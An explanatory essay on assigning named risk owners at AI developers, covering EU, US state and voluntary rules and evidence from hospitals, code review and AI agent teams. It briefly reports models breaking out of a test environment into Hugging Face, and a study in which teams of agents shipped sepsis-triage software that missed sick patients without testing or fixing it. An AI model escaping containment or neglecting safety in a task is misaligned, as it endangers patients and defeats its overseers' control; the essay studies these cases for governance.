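The limit of eight reports matches the risk that Falk accepted, so nobody has to argue about how many is too many when reports come in. Customers can't report a deletion they haven't noticed, so Marsh should also have someone check a sample of deletions each week.

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks would cover a hazard this small. The Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A developer needs a separate approval route for ordinary hazards, in which the person who accepts the risk has a rank that suits the harm, as in the American military matrix.

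The expiry date is stricter than anything in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Every six months it also decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, though it can skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. These checks are sensible, but the framework sets no expiry date for approvals. By contrast, the fictional developer's agent loses its permission to delete files if everyone forgets about 1 June.

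The clause about model changes will cause Marsh more trouble. If another team upgrades the underlying model on 10 April, Falk's acceptance ends that day, and the trials Wolski has finished were run on a model that customers no longer use. Marsh needs advance notice of every upgrade, enough time to repeat the trials, and the authority to keep the agent on the old model until Falk has signed again.

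## Which AI laws and codes require a responsible person?

Few laws would have required the fictional developer to appoint a risk owner like Helen Marsh or a risk acceptor like Ingrid Falk. Most AI rules place duties on companies and let each company decide who carries them out. The European Union (EU) comes closest to assigning responsibility to individuals, with a voluntary code that makes senior executives the owners of a model's most serious risks. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies.

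### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These risks come from the models' most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice to help providers comply. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains ten commitments, and the eighth concerns who is responsible for what. It separates four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that would normally satisfy it:

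| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking on it, including by doing risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
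| Assurance | Telling the board or council whether the work is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

This is the "three lines" model with a board committee above it. Owners must belong to the part of the company's governing body that sets strategy and runs the business day to day, so a compliance officer several levels down would not qualify. They must also run the activities that create the risk. A head of research, for example, can change how the company trains a model without persuading another department. But the same executive usually wants the model finished, so the code assigns monitoring to someone who does not run research or products.

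The executives then pass narrower duties to the managers of particular research fields or products. Marsh, as director of office products, would be one of these managers, with the head of product above her. (The deletion of a few customers' files isn't a systemic risk, but the same managers would handle the risks that are.)

Commitment 8 also requires the company's governing body to oversee whether people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A research leader could cite this provision when asking for more computing power to monitor a training run. The provision gives people in these roles part of the authority included in the standard definition of a risk owner, but not the power to hold back a release.

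One gap in the code is that ownership is divided by department, so a single risk can have several owners. Suppose the head of research oversees the training of a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and the head of product then connects it to the internet. The danger depends on both decisions, but each executive owns only part of it, and the chief risk officer, who can see both parts, owns neither. A company could solve this by making one of the executives responsible for cyber risk as a whole, which the code allows but doesn't require.

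The other gap is risk acceptance. Under Commitment 4 the company decides whether to proceed with a model, using its own criteria, but none of the four responsibilities in Commitment 8 is to accept the residual risk. The head of product could therefore both own a risk and accept it. The American military would not let a programme manager do both for a Serious or High risk.

Companies can also depart from the model arrangement if another one suits their structure. Smaller companies may give oversight to a single board member, and the code includes internal and external auditors only "if available". This flexibility is reasonable for a firm of 40 people, but a large developer could use it to justify a much looser arrangement.

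### What the EU can enforce

Providers can ignore the code and show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act either (*Code of Practice*, 2025). A signatory that left an owner's post vacant would be breaking a voluntary commitment, but to fine the company, the Commission would have to show that it had broken the Act itself, for example by failing to manage its systemic risks. The vacancy would be useful evidence.

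The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent would be €600 million. The company would pay the fine, not the executive who owned the risk. In the UK, by contrast, senior bankers can be penalised personally.

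The AI Office began cautiously. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

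Asking who owns a risk would suit a small regulator. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities takes specialists and a lot of computing, but one official could ask OpenAI who, in July 2026, owned the risk of a model escaping its test environment, and what that person knew before the model broke into Hugging Face. Signatories of the code have to keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk so they can show the AI Office, on request, that they are following it. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, through which an employee could report that a risk owner's post had been empty for months.

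高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people watch the system in use, so they are closer to action owners than to risk owners. The EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.

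### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's "internal governance practices", but the law lets the developer decide what those practices are. This probably explains the vague sentence on governance that OpenAI and xAI share. It covers the subject the law lists and would be very hard to break.

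SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A designated risk owner would clearly qualify, but an engineer who noticed a problem while working on something else might have to argue that handling it was part of their job. A company that leaves these responsibilities vague can therefore leave its staff unsure whether they are legally protected.

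The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required a large developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, and these appear to have removed the clause. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

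The dropped clause would have given staff and regulators a senior person to approach when a company broke one of its own rules. It would not have created risk owners. A person responsible for compliance makes sure that the company publishes the right documents and meets its deadlines, and could do this perfectly while the company released a dangerous model.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much an audit can reveal about risk ownership will depend on what the company has promised in its framework. If the framework lists an owner for each risk, the auditor can interview the owners and ask what they have stopped or changed, but almost any organisation chart would satisfy a promise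 of "governance practices" alone.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

According to Forlini, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI had promised to assess each new model in four categories of risk and give it a tier from one to three in each. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI has committed to use. But OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September.

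OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

This reply is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI assessed Astra's cyber abilities and gave them its highest rating, "critical". It is much weaker for loss of control, which is one of the four categories in the May framework. The older Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so OpenAI can't use it to fill the gap. OpenAI also released Astra only weeks after disclosing that its models had broken out of a test environment.

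The Midas Project's analysis is an accusation, not a ruling, and outsiders can see only what OpenAI publishes. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, though lawyers could argue about whether that was enough.

If California did find three violations, the fines could reach $3 million. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding that month. The maximum fine would be 0.01 per cent of that sum, so the penalty alone gives the company little reason to check that it keeps its promises, though the bad publicity may have done it more harm.

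OpenAI OpCo LLC would be liable to California for any violation, but the framework makes none of the company's officers responsible for the loss-of-control tier.

If the head of preparedness had owned that risk, they would have had to produce a tier or explain its absence before the June release, and whoever approved the release would have known it was missing. If OpenAI's lawyers had decided the tiers were unnecessary, the owner probably couldn't have overruled them, but the approval record would show who made the decision and why. If the omission was an oversight, an owner would have had two chances to correct it before Astra.

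A company's commitments need owners for the same reason that its hazards do. A lawyer and an engineer could list every commitment in each published framework and assign each one to a person with a date. A 20-page framework might contain 60 commitments and take them a day, and an auditor could then check each item on the list.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) addresses companies' internal oversight more directly than the state laws do. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. They agreed to set up controls that monitor their models during training and deployment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator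 should assess them, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

The accord puts unusual emphasis on follow-through. The internal team must check that the company fixes any problems found, and the board committee must ensure that it does. But neither group would normally fix the problems itself, so the companies will have to add an action owner and a date for each problem themselves.

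The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" for its board committee to meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

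Under this timetable, the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due. The auditor could use that month to ask who will be responsible for each control and what happens when that person is away. They would have to avoid designing the controls themselves, or they would later be judging their own work.

Senior executives signed the accord by hand, including five chief executives and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They signed for their companies, and none of the four layers gives a signatory a personal duty. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu reported. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". A company that misses a deadline will face embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later, since the accord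 leaves open the possibility of legislating its measures.

### Two voluntary standards

Some older guidance refers to individuals more directly. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends, under the heading Govern 2, that organisations document who does what about AI risks, train those people and give them the power to act. It also recommends that executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. This is close to the standard definition of a risk owner, who has both accountability and authority, but the framework is voluntary and Govern 2 doesn't call for an owner for each risk.

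ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, includes a similar control. Cyberday's *A.3.2*, a software vendor's guide to the standard, describes it as "mandatory" to document and assign all AI roles, responsibilities and accountabilities. This applies only to organisations that choose to follow the standard, though a customer can require certification in a contract. A small downstream deployer may therefore feel more pressure from this standard than from the state laws, which apply to much larger companies.

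### Should the law go further?

California could require more detail in developers' safety frameworks without passing a new law on individual responsibility. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how companies design their own safety practices under SB 53 and the government verifies their claims. As the state puts the law into effect, it must decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. It could require each developer to publish a list of the positions that own its catastrophic risks.

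The report warns that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, and leave society exposed if they wait. A list of posts carries little risk of entrenching a bad policy. A law that required a particular test for biological knowledge could be obsolete within a year, but a company will still need somebody to own biological risk. The list would also produce evidence, because researchers could compare developers that have clear risk owners with those that don't.

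Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum has said that it is very hard to establish a single, clear line of responsibility for AI, and that the companies supplying the technology, the organisations using it and governments must share responsibility. This is right about the whole supply chain, but it is a weaker objection to having one owner inside each company.

A bigger danger is that companies would comply by naming junior staff who could take the blame but couldn't delay a release. The EU's rule that owners must be executives is the best protection against this in these texts. Lawmakers could combine it with California's rule that companies must keep their published promises, and require one owner per risk. A developer that left its cyber risk post empty would then be breaking the law, and a regulator could confirm this by sending one letter asking who held the post.

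| Instrument | Who has to answer for a risk? | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them | Voluntary; helps to show compliance with the AI Act, which carries fines |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The organisation using the system, which must assign people to oversee it | Postponed to December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
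| California, SB 53 | The company, which must follow its own framework | In force; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The company, with a yearly independent audit | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | The company, through an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Voluntary; first deadline on 31 December 2026 |
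| NIST, Govern 2 | Executives for decisions about risk; staff with documented roles | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.3.2 | Staff with documented roles | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |

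## Does naming an owner get safety work finished?

A regulator can find out with one letter whether a developer has a risk owner, but filling the post helps little if hazards stay open just as long afterward. Most of the evidence on this comes from hospitals and ordinary software teams, where researchers counted delayed reviews, missed test results and unfinished safety actions. They didn't study safety hazards at AI developers. Their findings suggest that a named person usually gets to a task sooner than a group does, but that naming someone achieves little if that person can't change how the work is done.

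### Five measures of follow-through

"Finished" can mean several things in safety work. Suppose the developer of the office agent logs 100 hazards in a year and wants to know how well its teams handle them.

| Measure | Invented result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share closed | 80 of 100 | Teams may close the easy hazards and leave the worst |
| Time to closure | Half closed within 30 days | An average of the closed hazards leaves out those still open |
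| Share overdue | 15 of 100 | Owners can move the due date |
| Recurrence | 6 of the 80 closed hazards came back within six months | Nobody finds a recurrence without looking for it |
| Quality of the fix | A reviewer rates 30 of the 80 fixes as strong | Reviewers may disagree about what counts as strong |

A named owner could easily improve the first three and make the last two worse. If Helen Marsh's bonus depends on closing hazards by their due dates, she has a reason to accept weaker evidence that a hazard is closed. Hospitals have a partial remedy, which is to grade the strength of each proposed fix. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) graded the recommendations that followed serious incidents in Hong Kong's public hospitals as strong, medium or weak. On a scale like that, a folder that keeps deleted files would rank above an email asking customers to be careful.

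Researchers rarely collect all five measures. They usually measure speed or completion, which are the easiest to count, so even a good result doesn't show whether the problem stayed fixed.

### A randomised trial at Meta

The best evidence that naming a person matters by itself comes from code review. At Meta, an engineer must get at least one colleague to approve a code change, and can ask either a person or a whole team. When the request goes to a team, each member may assume that somebody else will do it.

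In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 12,500 code authors into two equal groups. For one group, review requests went to a team as usual. For the other, software also named one person, picked at random from the three it ranked as the best reviewers for that change. Naming someone cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6 per cent.

The reviewers didn't seem to rush, since the time they spent looking at each change did not fall measurably. One developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other work, but the researchers found no significant delay in changes that already had an individual reviewer. Meta then adopted the system for every change that an author had sent only to a team.

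The authors who got a named reviewer were chosen at random, so better managers or bigger budgets in one group can't explain the result. Meta had also tried steering reviews towards less busy people, in an experiment with 28,000 authors. That cut the top-ranked reviewer's workload by about 18 per cent but did not shorten reviews, so finding someone with spare time evidently doesn't have the same effect as telling a particular person that the job is theirs.

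A code review is a much easier task to own than a hazard, though. A review takes hours or days, and the code's author is waiting and can chase the reviewer, whereas a hazard can take months and often nobody is waiting. The researchers measured speed, not whether the reviewers caught more bugs. Their software also chose people who knew the code, so the 11.6 per cent result might have been worse with a random member of the team. The trial covered Meta's social networks, virtual reality products and internal tools, not its AI models.

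### Why groups leave things undone

The underlying problem is that people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated this in 1968 with students who heard, over an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

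A group may still help the victim about as reliably as one person would. If five people each have a 31 per cent chance of helping, and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single listener. But a hazard log is full of dull tasks, for which each person's chance of volunteering is probably far lower. If it is 5 per cent, a team of five will leave the task undone 77 per cent of the time.

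Being answerable also changes how people think, sometimes for the worse. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed the experiments in 1999, concluded that people think more self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. A developer should therefore appoint the risk owner before anyone has chosen the safeguards, and should ask how the owner reached a decision as well as how it turned out. An owner appointed after an incident will mostly defend choices that they or other people have already made.

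### One alert, two doctors

In a hospital, an abnormal test result that nobody has followed up is much like a hazard that someone has found but not dealt with. Singh, Thomas and colleagues, in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, tracked 1,196 alerts about abnormal scans and X-rays at an American veterans' hospital and its clinics. After four weeks, nobody had acted on 92 of them. Of those 92 patients, 26 turned out to have a new diagnosis, including 11 with cancer.

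The alert usually went to one clinician, but if a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in had ordered the scan, the patient's regular doctor automatically received it too. The odds that nobody followed up in time were about twice as high with two recipients as with one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). If staff missed 5 per cent of alerts sent to one clinician, doubled odds would mean they missed about 9.5 per cent of those sent to two.

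The researchers suggest that each doctor may have assumed the other was handling the alert. When they phoned about neglected results, seven clinicians said, unprompted, that following up was someone else's job. However, the study did not randomize which alerts went to two people. Patients whose scans were ordered by a stand-in may already have had more disjointed care, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had recorded. The confidence interval also includes effects close to zero.

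Opening an alert made little difference to whether clinicians acted on it in time. They failed to do so for 7.3 per cent of the alerts they opened and 9.7 per cent of those they didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. An AI developer that sets a deadline for acknowledging alerts therefore also needs one for acting on them.

### The wrong name and the absent owner

At the same hospital, laboratory staff often received stool samples to test for hidden blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer, with no record of which doctor had ordered the test. They entered a laboratory worker as the person ordering it, expecting the software to alert the patient's regular doctor as well. Because of a wrong setting, the software alerted only the laboratory worker, who could do nothing with the result.

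In *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) found that 29.9 per cent of these positive results had no follow-up within 30 days. After technicians corrected the setting, the figure dropped to 5.4 per cent and stayed low for the four months of monitoring. For tests whose alerts had always reached a doctor, it was 4.5 per cent before the correction and 6.6 per cent afterwards, so a general improvement at the hospital can't explain the drop.

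The correction also gave doctors information they had lacked, so this doesn't test naming alone. But the computer record had contained a name all along. A developer that fills every owner field in its log could have the same problem if, for example, the owner of a model's cyber risks isn't on the list of people who receive the test results.

Even the right person may not act. Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016), in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, describe a project in which investigators emailed the patient's own doctor about a delayed result, then telephoned, and went to the clinic's director if that failed. Follow-up improved but was still "incomplete", and the resulting advice was to give doctors a team or software to help them keep track.

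A single owner can also be away. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which draws on investigations at American veterans' hospitals, describes biopsy results sent to a clinician on maternity leave with nobody covering her inbox. Another clinician, covering for a colleague, received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. Naming a recipient did not prevent either problem, so a hazard log needs a deputy for each owner and someone to count how many hazards each person already has.

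### What becomes of hospital safety actions

After a patient comes to harm, hospitals often investigate and draw up a list of actions to prevent a repeat. These lists resemble a hazard log more closely than test results do, because the work can take months and nobody outside is waiting for it. Three groups of researchers followed such actions to see how many the staff carried out:

| Study | Who was responsible? | Actions carried out |
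|---|---|---|
| Wrigstad and colleagues, Sweden | The manager who had commissioned the investigation | 45%, with the outcome of another 22% unknown |
| François and colleagues, France | A named person for 53% of the actions | 76%, fully or partly |
| Myren and colleagues, Netherlands | A named person for every action | 95% |

The pattern looks like good evidence for naming people, but each study has a different explanation for its result.

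*Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2014) reports on interviews with managers at a Swedish university hospital about 254 recommendations from 50 investigations. The manager who had commissioned an investigation was ultimately responsible for following it up, so every recommendation had an owner in principle. But managers changed jobs. A new chief medical officer had looked at only 3 of the 29 relevant investigations before the interviews, and new heads of department had looked at 6 of 41. The hospital had no proper system for recording what anyone had done, so nobody could tell the researchers what had become of 56 recommendations.

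Managers had acted on 47 per cent of the recommendations that their own department could carry out, 42 per cent of those that needed another part of the hospital, and one of the seven that needed someone outside the hospital. The last group is tiny, but the pattern roughly fits the idea that owners finish what they control. The owner's seniority made almost no difference. Staff had acted on 43 per cent of recommendations when the chief medical officer was responsible and 46 per cent when a head of department was.

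The French result is weaker evidence for naming an owner than it seems. *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences* (François, Prate and colleagues, 2016) followed 282 actions that doctors had agreed at meetings about deaths and complications in three university hospitals. The researchers scored each action out of six and gave a point for having a person in charge, so a higher score can't show that naming someone led to better results. They also didn't publish separate completion rates for actions with and without a named person.

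Their totals still limit the possible completion rates. Of the 282 actions, 150 had a named person and 132 did not, and staff carried out 215 at least partly. Those 215 must include at least 65 unnamed actions, or about half of them, even if staff carried out every named one. At the other extreme, staff could have carried out all 132 unnamed actions and only 83 of the named ones, or 55 per cent. The published figures are therefore consistent with naming a person having helped a lot, made no difference or done harm.

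The Dutch team combined named owners with deadlines and repeated follow-up. Myren, de Hullu and colleagues (2022), in *Cyclic workflow to improve implementation of learning points*, worked with one department on 39 tasks from ten meetings. Each task had a person, a goal, a start date and a finishing date. A researcher contacted that person after two weeks, a month and, if necessary, three months, and every meeting ended with a 15-minute check of earlier tasks. Staff finished 37 of the 39. The two unfinished tasks belonged to people from other departments, who were harder to motivate. The study had no comparison group, and interviewees credited the reminders and a culture in which people could admit that they were behind.

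Local ownership doesn't always work better than a central team. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* describes a hospital that asked each patient's clinical team to investigate serious infections with a drug-resistant bacterium. The investigations happened only after the infection control team took them over. Although the clinical teams knew the patients best, the infection control team had the time and the method, and investigating infections was already its job.

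Naming someone is common advice despite the thin evidence. *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds*, a review of meetings like those in France, recommends a timeline and a lead person for each plan. Google's published example of a report on a software failure lists an owner beside every action. But in *Systematic exploration of local reviews of the care of maternal deaths*, only 77 of 140 reviews in the UK and Ireland gave both a timeline and a person responsible.

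### Good habits come together

Organisations that name owners also tend to do other things well, and this makes most comparisons between them unreliable. François, Lecoanet and colleagues (2018), in *Experience feedback committees*, studied 20 safety committees in one French hospital. The committees that agreed on more actions recorded more named people and more deadlines. They had also looked at more than twice as many incidents and completed a median of seven investigations, against one for the rest. If their departments became safer, nobody could tell which of these habits deserved the credit. (Part of the difference in names is simple arithmetic, since a committee with more actions has more places to put a name.)

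Comparing closure rates for hazards with and without named owners can be badly misleading. Suppose a developer has two divisions with 100 hazards each. The first reviews its log every week and names an owner for 90 of its hazards. The second rarely opens its log and names an owner for 30. The first closes 80 per cent of its hazards and the second closes 40 per cent, whether or not the hazards have owners.

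Across the company, staff close 84 of the 120 hazards that have an owner (72 in the careful division and 12 in the other), or 70 per cent. They close 36 of the 80 without an owner, or 45 per cent. Naming an owner appears to raise the closure rate by 25 percentage points, although in this example it has no effect.

Comparing hazards with and without named owners can also understate how much owners help. Managers may name owners only for the hardest hazards and leave the simple ones to the team. Owned hazards would then close more slowly even if the owners were helping. An auditor making this comparison should at least do so within one division, among hazards of similar difficulty.

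### A named doctor for every older patient

From April 2014, general practices in England had to offer every patient aged 75 or over, millions of people in all, a named, accountable general practitioner (GP). The GP would take lead responsibility for making sure the patient received the care they needed. The government hoped that older people would see the same doctor more often and stay out of hospital.

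The age limit made a good test possible. People just under and just over 75 have similar health, so a sudden jump in their care at that age probably comes from the policy. This method, called regression discontinuity, avoids the problem of careful practices choosing to name more doctors, because the rule applied to all practices. *Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners*, by Barker, Lloyd and Steventon, applied the method to 255,469 patients at 200 practices.

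The practices followed the rule, and the share of patients with a named GP jumped from 3.5 per cent just below age 75 to 79.8 per cent just above it. But over the next nine months the researchers found no effect on continuity of care, which they measured as the share of a patient's appointments with the doctor they saw most. A patient who sees the same GP at three out of five appointments scores 0.6. The estimated effect was 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.02, so even the most favourable plausible result was tiny. The number of appointments, referrals to specialists and most common tests didn't measurably change either. Cholesterol tests fell at 75, but they had also fallen at that age a year earlier, before the policy existed.

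Nine months might be too short to show a benefit. Tammes, Payne and colleagues compared the two years before the policy with the two years after it in *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (2019). Continuity declined by about the same amount among patients over 75 and younger patients. Emergency admissions rose in both groups, but faster among the older patients. This is weak evidence that named GPs caused admissions, because the older group was also reaching the ages at which health fails fastest. The comparison is weaker in its final year because England extended the scheme to adults of all ages in April 2015. Still, neither study shows any sign of a delayed benefit.

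The most likely reason is that the policy changed little beyond the patient's record. A practice had to assign the patient a GP, tell the patient and enter a code to prove it. The rule didn't change how receptionists booked appointments, and the standard letter told patients they didn't need to do anything. Barker and colleagues conclude that such schemes may work better if practices get support to change how they run. The named GPs were accountable, but they had no extra time and no control over the appointment book, so they lacked the authority that the standard definition of a risk owner also requires.

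The researchers couldn't tell whether patients were seeing their own named GP, and they left out the patients at highest risk of an emergency admission, who already had a separate scheme. They also measured patterns of care, not whether GPs completed specific tasks. Even so, this is the largest test of an accountability rule among these studies, and it should worry anyone drafting a law that would require AI developers to list their risk owners. A company could comply as the practices did, by naming an owner for every risk without changing anyone's work.

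### Code with a clear owner

Software engineers have studied ownership for years, though they usually mean something different by it. In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues measured how much of the work on each component of Windows Vista and Windows 7 came from its main contributor, and how many people with little experience of the component had changed it. Both measures were related to the number of faults before release and failures afterwards.

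*An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found similar relationships in Vista, the Firefox browser and the programming tool Eclipse, but the strength of the effect varied by project. Foucault and colleagues later repeated the analysis on open-source software, and their results cast doubt on whether ownership affects quality in general.

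In these studies, a component's owner is whoever wrote most of its code, not someone a manager made accountable for it. If components with a clear owner fail less often, that may be because the owner understands them. Simple components may also need fewer contributors and have fewer faults, whoever owns them. The studies are useful for choosing owners in a hazard log. Knowing the system well gives an owner an advantage that a title doesn't, and a developer loses that advantage when it assigns a hazard to whichever manager has room on their list.

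### A safety lead for AI agents

Experiments on whole organisations are hard to run because few companies will reorganise repeatedly for a researcher, but researchers can repeatedly reorganise teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model, and compared them with a single agent doing the same job.

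In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The researchers made it impossible to do both, so each team had to decide how many missed cases to tolerate. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. For two other models the gap was about 35 points, and for the two least capable it was 5 points or less.

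The researchers then read the agents' transcripts, using another Claude model to label them. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Each agent had a module to write, but none was assigned the safety of the whole program.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably help:

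- In a group chat, all nine agents could raise problems and ask questions. Results improved somewhat with two of the models.
- Reviewers had to approve each piece of work, in some versions with instructions to look for safety problems.
- The researchers told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw.
- Programmers had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who decided what to do.

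A designated safety lead worked better. The project manager chose one programmer to make sure that the finished system met the safety goal, and that agent could change any file, whoever had written it. On average across the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification from the project manager, for a gain of about 32 points.

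Making all eight programmers responsible for safety didn't close the gap, even though each had the same instruction to fix problems anywhere in the system. So the lead's success wasn't just the result of mentioning safety more often. Giving responsibility to the project manager, who could read the files but not edit them, didn't work either. The successful lead was one agent with both the duty and the means to act, which is very close to the standard definition of a risk owner.

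The researchers also checked how much of the benefit came from agents testing the system, finding harm and trying to fix it. Accounting for those three behaviours shrank the lead's advantage by 76 per cent but the written specification's by only 6 per cent, which suggests that the specification worked differently, by making every agent more cautious. This supports diffusion of responsibility as the explanation for the sepsis results. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller, and those behaviours explained it consistently for only one of the five models.

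These results apply most directly to companies that run teams of agents, which should give one agent the job of checking the whole. They are weaker evidence about people, because the agents were copies of a single model from one company and worked only for the length of one task. They had no careers, rivalries or other projects, and the safety lead couldn't go on leave or worry about upsetting an executive. Models also learn from human writing and are trained to follow instructions closely, so if they behave like human bystanders, the cause may be different. The experiment makes it more plausible that one person with authority will do better than eight who share the responsibility, but it doesn't show how much better in a company where that person has a launch date and a boss.

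### A trial that could isolate the name

An AI developer could test this on its own hazard log by randomly dividing its teams into two groups. The owner field would name the team in one group and a person on the team in the other. Everything else would have to match, including due dates, reminders, money for fixes and the independent reviewer. Otherwise the company couldn't separate the effect of naming a person from the effects of other changes, as in the Dutch hospital's experiment, which introduced names and reminders together.

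Suppose teams now close 60 per cent of their hazards on time, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 75 per cent. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is. Those choices give the two constants in the usual formula for the number of hazards in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 150

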